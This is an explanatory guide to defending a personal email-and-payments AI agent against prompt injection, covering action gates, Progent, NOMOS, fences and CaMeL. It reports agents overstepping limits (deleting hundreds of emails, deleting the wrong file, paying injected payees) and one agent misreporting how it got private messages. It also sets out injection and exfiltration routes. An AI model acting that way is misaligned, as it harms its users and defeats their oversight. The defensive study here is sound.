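An injection does damage only if hostile text reaches the model, the model can reach something valuable, and something then leaves the account or changes. Preventing any one of these stops the attack, even if the model is completely fooled. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam telling it to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or run it without any sensitive data. The developer could also let it read everything but send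 mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

Meta credits two earlier ideas, a similarly named policy from the Chromium browser project and programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". The trifecta describes how data can be stolen when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta's version also covers actions such as deleting files or placing an order.

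Maya's agent has all three properties. It reads strangers' mail, it can see her clients' contracts, and it can send messages and pay. Yet it runs every morning while she is asleep, which the rule forbids. She could divide the work into separate sessions with different tools:

- The morning summary reads all her mail and has no tool that sends or changes anything.
- Meeting replies go out automatically if the session reads only messages from clients' known addresses. If it reads all mail, it only prepares drafts.
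- Research on paper suppliers uses a browser with no signed-in accounts and no access to her mail or files.

Filing invoices is harder to fit within the rule. The agent has to open attachments from strangers in a private mailbox, and saving a file changes state, so under a strict reading Maya would have to approve each save. She might instead let the agent save unreviewed invoices to a folder that she never pays from directly. This departs from the rule, but a bad file in that folder can do little harm until she acts on it.

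The rule can fail even when someone follows it exactly. A trusted sender can pass on untrusted content, as when a client forwards a stranger's PDF or a thief takes over the client's mailbox. If the agent keeps a memory, untrusted content can also carry over from one session to another. The Frontier Model Forum warns that false information in memory can influence an agent long after the source is gone. An email with injected instructions might do nothing during the morning summary except make the agent save a note, which it then reads in a session that can make payments. Maya would have to keep the sessions from sharing memory or accept that the rule no longer holds between them.

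Two properties can also be enough to cause harm. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's inbox needed access to the mailbox and the ability to change it, but no hostile text. An agent with no private data can still follow instructions on a malicious web page to post content. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege.

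Most practical disagreement will be about the exception for supervised agents. Meta admits that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and the Forum suggests that approvals people click through may create only an illusion of oversight. Meta also concedes that asking a person is disruptive or ineffective when an agent runs in the background, which is how many people want a personal agent to work. Meta's own agent, Muse, works in the background and can connect to email. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), by a Meta vice president, explains that the company designed the system on the assumption that the agent may be under attack, and that all the agent's contact with the outside world passes through a check it can't override. It is unsettled whether an automated check is reliable enough to replace a person, and Meta offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects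 one user.

The rule is most useful to Maya as a quick test of a new connection. If adding a tool gives a session its third property, she should either remove something else or expect to supervise the session.

### Why an inbox opens other accounts

Most websites treat control of an email address as proof of identity. A user who forgets a password can request a reset link by email, and whoever opens the link can choose a new password. Many sites also email a one-time code to confirm a sign-in. An agent with permission to read a user's email can therefore use these links and codes to get into accounts that the user never connected.

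An attacker could enter Maya's address on a shop's "forgot password" page, then send her agent a plausible reason to forward the reset email. This works if the agent can read the reset link and has some way to send it out. An agent with a browser could also get into the account by accident. If it got stuck at the shop's sign-in page while trying to help, it could request a reset, find the link in her inbox and open it. The access Maya granted to her email would then have given the agent access to her shop account, which is a form of the privilege escalation that CISA warns about.

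The account that controls the agent may be exposed in the same way. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my login* explains that a user who can't complete a sign-in through a notification on another device can choose to receive a one-time code by email. If the agent reads that mailbox, it can read a login code for the account that controls it.

OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting closes this route. It requires a passkey or a physical security key, and it disables passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and account recovery by email. The user has to keep a set of single-use recovery keys instead. Storing them in a folder the agent can read would undo this protection.

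Makers reportedly differ in how they handle sign-in codes in connected mail. Muse reportedly filtered out these messages at launch. In November 2026, Dots reportedly became able to use them with the user's approval, given either once or always. A filter is safer when it recognizes the message, but it can miss some because sites word these emails in many ways, and blocking a code keeps the agent from signing in. Approving a single use lets the agent finish one job. Choosing "always" lets the agent use the mailbox to get into any site that sends codes there, without asking again, which is hard to justify to save a few taps. Maya can find out how her agent behaves by requesting a code for an unimportant account and asking the agent to find it.

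Her best protection, which doesn't depend on the agent's maker, is to move the recovery address for her bank, her password manager and the agent's own account to a second mailbox that she never connects to the agent. She can also use passkeys or an authenticator app where a site supports them, after checking that an emailed link can't replace them.

### Keeping credentials from the model

Developers can keep a token from the model by giving the agent a meaningless placeholder to include in each request. A separate program, outside the environment where the agent runs, replaces the placeholder with the real token as the request leaves. Muse's Sentinel, which kept Wardle from obtaining a mail token, works this way. If an injected instruction causes the model to send its token to an attacker, the attacker receives only the placeholder, which does not work outside this setup.

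The program that swaps in the real token also has to check where each request is going. Otherwise, a misled agent could send a request to an attacker's server, and the program would attach the real token to it.

For websites that accept only a password, the equivalent is a password manager that fills in the form itself. 1Password announced its version on October 22, 2026, with partners including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. When the request appears on her device, Maya should check the website's address as well as the agent's explanation, because a misled agent might have reached an imitation of the print shop's site. Xcelcor reports that ChatGPT also has its own sign-in form, which passes a typed password to the browser without showing it to the model. The same article recommends leaving website access for Dots on "Always ask", so that a dot asks permission before opening each new site.

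Neither method protects secrets left in the account. The agent that Varonis tested found cloud keys in ordinary messages and sent them to an impostor. Before connecting anything, Maya should search her mail and files for passwords, card numbers and recovery codes, move what she finds into a password manager, and delete the originals.

### A separate mailbox for the agent

An agent can have its own email address instead of acting as its user. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) describes how Muse users can do this and give the agent specific messages without handing over the whole inbox. Maya, for example, would forward an invoice to the agent's address.

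This solves several of the problems above. The agent's mailbox contains no old contracts, and reset links for Maya's accounts never arrive there. A broad scope such as `gmail.readonly` exposes little when the mailbox holds only 30 forwarded invoices. The agent sends messages from its own address, so clients can see who is writing, and Maya can later tell the agent's mail from her own. She can end the arrangement by closing the agent's mailbox.

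The drawback is that she has to choose which messages to forward. An agent that sees only those messages can't notice one she overlooked, and catching such messages may be the main reason she wanted an agent. If she forwards everything automatically, the agent can again read all her incoming mail, including password reset links. An invoice with hidden instructions is also still dangerous when forwarded. If strangers learn the agent's address, they can write to it directly unless it accepts mail only from her.

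Websites are less ready for agents with identities of their own. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among its open problems because standards such as OAuth were designed for predictable software and a single authenticated party, either a person or a fixed machine. A print shop has only customer accounts, so Maya couldn't register her agent as a separate user with an $80 spending limit. She would have to open a second customer account for it and keep her other addresses and cards out of that account.

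For occasional tasks such as filing invoices, the separate mailbox seems clearly better. For the morning summary, which needs her real inbox, Maya is better off granting read-only access and moving her recovery addresses elsewhere.

### The dispute over a columnist's messages

In late September 2026, *Inc.* columnist Jason Aten wrote that Muse had read private messages on a Mac without permission. Meta's vice president of communications, Andy Stone, denied this, saying Muse can't read the Messages app unless the user turns on both the Messages connector and Full Disk Access, a macOS permission that gives access to nearly all files on the computer. David Singleton added that to grant this permission, the user must manually change the system settings, confirm a second time and restart the app, and that a bug in Muse couldn't bypass those steps. Aten maintained that Full Disk Access was off,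 according to InternetUA's *Заплутався і прочитав* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting.

When Aten asked the agent how it got the messages, it said it had read them from notification banners. Singleton said this was also wrong, and that the model had become confused about its own actions.

Reece (2026), a Mac developer, tried to reproduce the access and describes the results in *Muse privacy and trust*. Reece added test code to another app that, like Muse, runs without the restrictions of Apple's app sandbox, and macOS refused to let the app read the Messages database. Reece then tried to go through Terminal, which might already have the permission, and macOS displayed a prompt that Aten would have noticed. These tests support Meta's account of the database, but they don't cover every way that message text can appear on a screen. Reece also concedes that it is hard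 to establish afterward what happened on Aten's machine.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* describes another complaint, from a man who asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He said that it agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer his home address. InternetUA reports that Meta investigated what appears to be the same case and concluded that the user had granted the extended permissions that led to the leak. If so, the agent stayed within its permissions, and the seller hadn't understood what they allowed.

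Meta staff later complained too. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report on internal posts in which they described Muse reading chats in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and posting bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents. The posts don't settle what happened to Aten, but they make it harder to dismiss such reports as user error.

Aten's case shows why an agent's own account of its permissions is unreliable. Maya should instead check the privacy settings on her computer, the list of connected apps at her mail provider, and the list of signed-in sites in the agent's browser, because these are where the permissions are enforced. If she takes a dated screenshot of each on the day she connects the agent, she will have the record that Aten and Meta lacked. She can also ask the agent to fetch something that should be out of reach, such as a test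 message in an app she never connected. If it succeeds, she has found a permission she didn't know about.

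## Writing rules that allow, hold or block each action

An action gate checks the details of each action, so it can distinguish a short note to a client from a bundle of contracts sent to a stranger, which even a carefully chosen scope can't do.

### What the gate receives

When the model writes a tool call, the surrounding software passes it to the gate before anything reaches the mail service. The gate receives the tool's name, its arguments (for an email, the recipients, text and attachments), the account owner's identity and the current task. If the gate blocks the call, the software usually returns an error to the model, which may try another way to finish the task.

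For example, when the invoice with faint text leads the agent to email the month's invoices to an outsider, the gate checks the recipient against the people Maya writes to, finds no match and holds the message.

These rules work only if the model can't alter them. An agent with a terminal or a tool for writing files may be able to edit rules stored on the same computer. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) includes the standing instructions of an OpenClaw assistant, which forbid it to modify its own instruction files. That ban would be unnecessary if the assistant couldn't modify them. Gate rules belong somewhere the agent can't write, such as in a separate program that runs under another login.

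The gate also needs to verify facts without relying on the agent. If it trusts the agent to report that Maya approved a payment, an injected instruction can make the agent report an approval she never gave. Every route into the account has to pass through the gate. Rules on the mail tool don't cover a browser signed in to the same mailbox, and a browser tool call may specify only where to click, which gives the gate very little information to judge it by. Maya should keep the agent's browser signed out of her webmail.

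### Why telling the agent to ask first isn't enough

Summer Yue, a Meta director, told her OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. In February 2026 she connected it to her larger, primary inbox, and it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it.

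Yue said the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). When a conversation grows too long for the model, compaction replaces the older parts with a summary. The summary evidently left out her one-sentence instruction. A bigger mailbox produces more text and so more compaction, which may be why the problem didn't appear in the test inbox.

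The published accounts are based on Yue's own posts and differ on the extent of the damage. Fortune (2026) quotes her describing the agent deleting her inbox, while the Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete emails. However many emails the agent deleted, a daily limit counted by the gate would still have applied after the agent lost its instruction.

Irarrázaval's public test is respectable evidence for the other side. He invited people to email the OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded, although the only protection described was a security prompt of a few lines. Irarrázaval credits the model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection. The result is good against hostile strangers, but the assistant had orders not to reply to email, so it had few ordinary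 tasks in which revealing the secrets could seem reasonable. After about 500 messages, it also noted in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. The test also doesn't cover failures that occur without an attacker, as happened with Yue's agent.

### Sorting actions by what they could cost

To decide which actions need a rule, Maya can go through the agent's tools and consider whether she could undo each action, who would see the result and how much she could lose.

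Maya can often undo an action only for a limited time. She can unarchive an email whenever she likes, but Gmail permanently deletes messages after 30 days in the trash, and some mail apps let her take back a sent email only within a few seconds. The audience for an action may be Maya alone, a client she already deals with, a stranger, or anyone who has a link. The amount at stake includes data as well as money, and it grows with repetition. Wrongly archiving one email is a nuisance, but doing it 200 times could lose her a week.

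The worst of these answers determines whether an action is allowed, held or blocked. The agent can go ahead with an action if Maya can undo it, nobody else sees it and it costs nothing. An action that reaches another person or spends money should wait for her approval, unless she can describe a safe version precisely enough for software to recognize it. She should block any permanent action that none of her tasks requires.

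Tool names are too coarse for this. "Send email" covers both a reply confirming Thursday and a message with 12 contracts attached, so the rules need conditions on the arguments:

| Action | Runs at once | Waits for Maya | Blocked | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Ordinary messages | Messages more than a year old | Mail from senders of sign-in codes | 200 messages a day |
| Write a draft | New drafts | Changes to Maya's own drafts | Deleting her drafts | 30 a day |
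| Reply to a known sender | One recipient, no link or attachment, in a session that reads only clients' mail | Other replies | Hidden (bcc) recipients | 10 a day |
| Write to a new address | Never | One new recipient at a time | Several new recipients | 3 a day |
| Delete mail | Never | Moving messages to the trash | Permanent deletion, emptying the trash | 20 messages a day |
| Save a file | New files in the folder for unreviewed invoices | New files in other private folders | Overwriting a file, saving to a shared folder | 20 a day |
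| Share a file | Never | One file with one known client | Public links, whole folders | 3 a day |
| Create a calendar event | No guests | Known guests | Unknown guests | 10 a day |
| Open a web address | Sites on Maya's list | Other sites | Password-reset links | 50 a day |
| Pay | Never | The print shop, up to $80, in a task Maya started | Other payees, any payment in the morning run | $150 a month in total |
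| Change a setting | Never | Never | Always | None needed |
| Anything else | Never | Never | Always | None needed |

An address is "known" if Maya wrote to it before she connected the agent. The agent can't edit the list of known addresses. If receiving a message made its sender known, an impostor could qualify by sending one email.

The limits should be slightly above the user's activity on their busiest normal day, and the gate has to count actions across sessions. Payments need a monthly limit as well as a limit on each payment, because an attacker can split a large sum into small transfers.

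The last row blocks any action that no other rule covers. A tool added in next month's update therefore stays blocked until Maya writes a rule for it, whereas a list of forbidden actions would allow anything its author didn't think of. If her product offers only "allow", "ask" or "never" for each tool, she can pick the strictest setting that still lets her tasks finish.

If an impostor writes as "Tom at the studio" and asks for the latest draft, these rules hold the agent's reply because the address is new. If a thief has taken over Tom's real mailbox, the address is known, but the rules still hold the reply because it has an attachment. In both cases Maya decides whether to send it, and how well she decides depends on what the approval request shows her.

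### Ways out that a rule on sending mail misses

Many tools that seem to have nothing to do with email can carry information out of an account:

- A calendar invitation delivers its title and description to every guest.
- Sharing a file gives someone access without Maya writing to them. Saving a file in a folder she already shares has the same effect, with no sharing action for the gate to notice.
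- Opening a web address transmits the address itself to the site's server. Anything the agent has put in the address, such as a client's name, goes with it, even if the page doesn't exist.
- An image in the agent's answer can leak data in the same way when an app loads it automatically, as happened in EchoLeak.
- Forms, comments and order notes on websites accept any text.
- Payments carry a memo. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a test attack that put a user's scheduled payments in the subject line of a $0 transfer.

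Makers of large products still miss such routes. On December 5, 2026, about 18 months after EchoLeak, *ReLeak* (Touil, 2026) reported that the security company Cato Networks had found three more routes by which an unopened email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an organization's data. Microsoft has patched all three.

Maya can look for these routes by checking every argument of every tool to see whether its contents could reach anyone else. This is why her table has rows for calendar guests, shared folders and web addresses.

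It is harder to write rules for combinations of actions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that a series of actions can cause harm even when each one is authorized. For example, the agent might copy a contract into a new file with an innocent name, which Maya then agrees to share. A gate that checks each call separately would not flag either step. Catching this requires rules that take account of what the agent has read.

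### A small gate for Proton Mail

Proton Mail encrypts messages so that Proton can't read them, and therefore offers no interface for outside apps to fetch them. Considus' *Proton Bridge MCP, AI access to Proton Mail that stays local* (2026) describes a way around this. Proton's Bridge program decrypts mail on the user's computer, and a server from the software maker Considus, running on the same machine, gives an AI assistant tools to access that mail. The server also controls which actions the assistant can take.

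The first control described in Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) removes tools from the assistant. In `readonly` mode it has no tool that can change mail or files. In `organise` mode it can file, label and draft, but only `full` mode includes the sending tools. The paper argues that removing a tool is better than refusing a call, because a refusal appears in the conversation and invites argument. Arguing can't change a refusal made by code, but a blocked agent may still try something else, so it is cleaner to remove a tool that no task needs.

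The second control restricts recipients. The server records where each address first appeared. The assistant can write to an address from a message's From, To, Cc or Reply-To line, but not to one that appeared only in the body of a message or in an attachment. The assistant can't override this rule, and the user can make an exception only in a configuration file that the assistant can't reach.

This rule would probably have stopped the October invoice campaign, because the hidden text supplied the forwarding address, but it would not have stopped "Dan" in the Varonis tests, because he asked for credentials to be sent in a reply to the address he was writing from.

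Considus' *How Proton Bridge MCP treats your mail* acknowledges such gaps. An attacker can make an address an accepted correspondent by copying it into the Cc line. The rule also covers only addresses in content the assistant read during the current session, so an address from elsewhere passes unchecked. A separate list limits which addresses the assistant can send from.

Thirteen tools, including those that send or delete, run only if the assistant adds `confirmed=true` to the call. The assistant is meant to show the user the details first. Considus calls this a speed bump, because a thoroughly misled assistant could add the flag without doing so. A real confirmation step needs an approval that the model can't produce.

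The server's logging is worth imitating because it records each change and refusal with the recipient and subject, but only the length of the message body, so the log doesn't become a second copy of the mailbox. Every tool that changes something also has a preview mode that runs all the checks without taking the action.

### Progent: rules for each task

Considus's rules are the same for every task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a gate whose rules can change with the task and during it. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions on its arguments, and gives a fallback for a blocked call. The fallback can end the run, ask the user or return an error message. Slightly simplified, two rules for Maya might look like this:

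```
forbid send_email when { 0 < attachments.length }, fallback: ask user
allow  send_email when { recipient in [Maya's clients] }
```

The gate checks each email without using a model, and it applies the "forbid" rules first. An email with an attachment is therefore held for Maya even if the recipient is a client. The gate lets through an email to a client if it has no attachment, and it blocks all other email because no rule allows it.

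A model can write the rules. Before the agent reads any outside content, the model turns the user's request into an initial policy that allows only what the task seems to need. The model may then propose changes as the agent works. For instance, once the agent has looked up the payee's account number, the model can propose restricting payment to that account.

By then hostile text may have influenced the model, so Progent uses a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) to compare the old and new policies. The solver searches for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If there is none, the change takes effect automatically because it only narrows the agent's permissions. Any change that widens them needs approval.

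Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a 2024 suite of agent tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and chat accounts with planted instructions. The agent and the rule-writing model were both GPT-4o:

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No gate | 39.9% |
| Model writes the initial rules, which never change | 2.5% |
| Model writes and updates the rules, with every widening approved automatically | 1.0% |
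| A person reviews the initial rules and every widening | 0% |

Only 6% of the updates widened the rules, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. The zero is a best case, though, because the test assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject an attacker's address. The researchers also left out two attacks that steer the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel, which no rule on tool calls could be expected to catch. Task completion fell only slightly, from 79.4% without a gate to 76.3% with model-written rules, according to figures Yu and colleagues quote from the paper's second version.

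*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hand-written policies are error-prone and that a model updating the rules after reading hostile content may loosen them. The solver addresses the second problem only if someone reviews the updates that loosen the rules. Progent also can't check clicks on a screen, so it can't control much of what Maya's agent does on the print shop's website.

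### NOMOS: rules compiled from a written policy

Organizations often have a written policy already, such as "pay only people the account holder has named or paid before." NOMOS, which Yu and colleagues developed at the company Corners, turns such a policy into fixed rules before the agent starts work. A model translates each sentence five times, choosing from a fixed list of conditions that the gate can test. Ordinary code then repairs or rejects faulty rules, and a majority vote among the five attempts decides which rules remain. When the agent runs, the gate relies only on tool results and the user's messages, not on the agent's claims.

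The checking was essential. The model turned a sentence in a shop's policy about authenticating the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for the shop. When the researchers switched the checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work at all.

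Another fault is easier to overlook because nothing appears broken. One rule compared the `recipient` of an action with the names the user had given, but the email tool called that argument `recipients`. The rule never fired. In the simulated office account, five of six such pairings of a rule with a tool were inactive, and attacks succeeded about as often as with no gate (7.7% against 7.3%). A further check repaired these mismatches, and with it NOMOS produced these results on AgentDojo:

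| Simulated account | Attacks succeeding, no gate | With NOMOS | Tasks completed, no gate | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Email, calendar and files | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Team chat | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The task figures come from runs without attacks. The loss depends on whether users name the people and places involved or expect the agent to find them. In the chat tests, a typical request was to summarize an article that a colleague had posted and send it to the team. To do this, the agent has to open a link it found in a message. An attacker would want it to do the same thing, and the rule blocks both the legitimate request and the attack.

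Maya's work is most like the email, calendar and files account, where the gate prevented the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete. NOMOS can only allow or block actions. A gate that can also hold an action would turn many of those failures into questions for Maya, so it would mostly interrupt her rather than leave work unfinished.

The zeros also need qualification. In 8 of 288 banking tests, an injected instruction led the agent to pay someone already in the account's history, which the policy allows. When the researchers substituted Llama-3.3-70B, injected instructions led it to send such payees $41,250 across 11 tests, most of it in four payments of $10,000. A limit on the monthly total, like Maya's, would have stopped nearly all of that. In the office account, the same model deleted 37 of the user's emails on an attacker's instructions, because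 the rule on deletion checked only that the user had asked for some change. AgentDojo didn't count these as successful attacks because the attacker's final goal failed.

In one test, a refusal led the agent to delete the wrong file. The user had asked it to delete file 11, and the gate refused. The agent then deleted file 1, which the gate permitted because the request contained the number 1 as a list marker.

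Corners hasn't released its code. The researchers wrote their own policies for AgentDojo because the suite doesn't include any, but they published every rule they enforced.

### Who should write the rules

Yu and colleagues also ran Progent's automatic version on the banking tasks, with the same small open model, Gemma 4 26B, for both systems. Progent reduced attack success from 46.5% to 5.6%, compared with zero for NOMOS. Completed tasks fell to 62.5%, compared with 70.8% for NOMOS, but with only 16 banking tasks, that difference could be chance. Most of the successful attacks occurred when the user asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month" or to pay the one in a certain file. Neither request names an account, so a model writing rules from the request alone has no way to determine which account to allow, a problem that a standing rule about whom the user pays avoids.

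Hand-written rules are not always better than model-written ones. In simulated airline customer service, the agent completed 47.6% of tasks under 10 model-written, machine-checked rules and 42.8% under 16 hand-written ones. But model-written rules can vary from one attempt to the next. NOMOS compiled the same travel policy twice and produced one strict rule for calendar events and one weak one. The main test used the weak rule, which let an attacker's event through.

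One person with a dozen rules seems better off writing them by hand. Maya knows which clients she writes to and what she spends on business cards, and she can read the whole list in two minutes. A company with hundreds of pages of policy has more reason to have a model write its rules, as long as software checks the result and a person reads it. Progent supports a sensible way to combine the two. Fixed, human-written rules apply first, and rules that a model writes for a particular task can't permit anything the fixed ones forbid.

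Maya should test the rules against past activity before relying on them, whoever wrote them. NOMOS does this with recordings of an agent working without a gate. In a simulated phone company, the policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model wrote this as a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every automatic check, but on the recordings it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks the agent had completed successfully. Maya can run the same test by hand on a month of her agent's log, marking what each row of her table would have held or blocked. If it would have stopped most of her ordinary meeting replies, she should fix the conditions before putting the table into use.

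## Restricting the agent once it has read untrusted text

The rules in Maya's table are based mainly on an action's details, such as its recipient and attachments. But the same email to a client is riskier if the agent has already opened a stranger's invoice, because instructions hidden in the invoice could have shaped the email. A gate can account for this by tracking where information came from.

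When the agent first reads untrusted content, the simplest such rule withdraws every tool that can carry information out of the account. Suppose Maya's agent has to send two payment reminders and then summarize the morning's mail. The gate allows the reminders. When the agent requests the first new message, the gate switches off sending, file sharing, calendar invitations and access to web addresses before handing over the message. If the message contains an instruction to forward Maya's contracts, the agent may try, but the call fails. The agent can still write the summary because it doesn't need those tools to do so.

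### What a fence guarantees

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) calls this rule a fence and proves what it achieves. The November paper covers agents that plan before they act. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed list of steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. A language model carries out the steps that need one, such as summarizing an email. A monitor, which is an action gate that keeps a record of what has happened so far, allows or denies every call.

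Security is hard to define for such an agent. An older standard, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data. An agent that answers meeting requests with Maya's free times would fail this standard, even though she wants it to share them. Calling an agent insecure whenever it obeys an injected instruction is also too strict, since the injection might only obtain free times that the agent would have given in response to an ordinary request.

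Dongol instead compares the real agent with a hypothetical reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

Suppose two versions of Maya's account differ only in a secret, such as her bank account number, and the attacker sends both the same emails. The agent leaks if different messages come back, because the attacker can then tell the two secrets apart. The real agent still passes if the attacker could also tell them apart through the reference agent, perhaps by sending it a different email. An injection that extracts Maya's free times therefore doesn't count against the real agent, but an injection that adds a password-reset code to the reply does, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

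Dongol points out a gap in the definition. Suppose the plan lets anyone guess a PIN and replies "right" or "wrong". For any two PINs, some guess would get different replies, so an injection that sends the attacker the whole PIN would still satisfy the definition. A stricter version of the definition closes this gap, and the fence satisfies that version too.

The fence theorem states that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor revokes every tool an injection can call at the first untrusted read and never grants any of them back. It holds under these conditions:

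- Each injection causes a single tool call, not a longer program of steps.
- The model's choice of when to obey doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers. The injected call itself may contain secrets.
- Every call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, and the attacker can't see refusals.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.
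- The run comes to an end. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the theorem also requires that the model can't keep obeying injections forever.

The proof works because injected calls are the only difference between the two agents, and the monitor silently denies all of them, so the attacker receives the same messages from both. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theorem.

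### Why the lock must come first

The plan can also withdraw the sending tool itself, with a step that Dongol calls a lock. Three examples in the paper differ only in where this step comes:

| Example | Order of steps | What an injected call can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret, in the interval before the lock |
| Middle | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Anything already in the agent's memory |
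| Early | Lock, read the email, read a secret | Nothing |

In the middle order, the agent can no longer send by the time it reads the secret, but it could already have leaked other private information. An agent rarely starts with an empty memory. Maya's keeps notes from earlier tasks, and an injected instruction could make the agent send them before the lock takes effect. The danger begins when the untrusted text reaches the model, so locking just before the agent opens the confidential file is too late to protect those notes.

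### What the fence leaves out

The theorem covers only leaks. If an injected instruction makes the agent delete Maya's mail without revealing anything, the agent can still count as relatively secure. The theorem also applies only to agents whose plan is fixed in advance. In the ordinary agent loop, the model chooses each call after seeing the last result, so there is no plan for a reference agent to follow. A fence is still sensible there, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that carries memory between sessions or has a browser the monitor doesn't control, and Maya's agent has a memory and a browser.

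The larger practical problem is that an agent that may not send after reading can't answer mail. Maya's agent has to open a meeting request before it can reply, and by then the fence has removed the reply tool. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't reply either, so even a monitor that denied every action would pass.

Restoring the tool after each message doesn't help while the old message is still in the model's context, because the model can follow instructions in it later. Starting a new session for each email solves that problem, but the agent still can't reply to the email it is reading. Dongol finds that a person can safely restore sending by approving one exact message, but not by approving the tool in general. The other way to let the agent reply is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions.

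### Two models, one of them without tools

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

To summarize Maya's latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it and store it under a name such as `$VAR1`, then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and displays it to Maya. The privileged model receives only the two names, so an instruction in the email never reaches it. The one exception is that it can receive an answer from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", because the controller can check the answer before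 passing it on.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant worse to use. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, also describes a security flaw in it. The quarantined model can't call a tool, but it can return a false answer that the privileged model uses without seeing. For example, an attacker can make it return the wrong email address, and the assistant will send the message there.

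### One request through CaMeL

The same DeepMind paper introduced CaMeL, which adds labels to the two-model design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting, when both his address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Suppose Maya makes that request. The privileged model, which sees only her words, writes a short program, roughly like this:

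```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
name    = ask_quarantined("Which file did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file    = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

A special interpreter runs the program one line at a time and attaches provenance labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the two kinds. "Sources" records where a value came from, and "Readers" records who may see it. In Maya's case the labels might be:

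| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A shared file that everyone at the meeting can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
| `name` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `address` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `file` | Maya's storage, under a name taken from the notes | Maya and Bob, who share the project folder |

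The first four lines run without a check because they only look things up. The system checks Maya's policy just before the interpreter calls `send_email`. Suppose the policy allows an email if she supplied the address herself or if the recipient already has permission to read everything in it. Otherwise, the system asks her whether to send it. Maya didn't supply the address, which came from the notes, but Bob has permission to read the file, so the system sends the email.

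Suppose someone has added a line to the notes telling AI systems to use a different address. The quarantined model may follow it and return the attacker's address. The program's five lines stay the same, because the privileged model wrote them before anything opened the notes. At the last line, the interpreter finds that the address didn't come from Maya and that its owner isn't allowed to read the file, so it stops and prompts her for approval. Without labels, the program would have sent the file to the attacker.

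A polite note saying that Bob had changed jobs would fail in the same way, because the false address would carry the same labels. An attacker who changed the file name instead could make the agent send Bob the wrong file, but only one that Bob was already allowed to read.

### What CaMeL can't do

CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the agent finds. Maya can ask it to send Bob a file, but not to "do whatever Bob asks in his email", because the privileged model would have to write the steps without knowing what they are.

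This limitation is clear in tests on less predictable work. *Agent-Sentry* (March 2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of ordinary tasks. Nearly all the completed tasks came from AgentDojo's four simulated accounts. On three others, which involved code repositories, shopping and daily errands, CaMeL completed none because its planner couldn't plan the whole flow of data in advance. The researchers were promoting a rival defense, but a second group later also found that CaMeL completed no tasks of these kinds.

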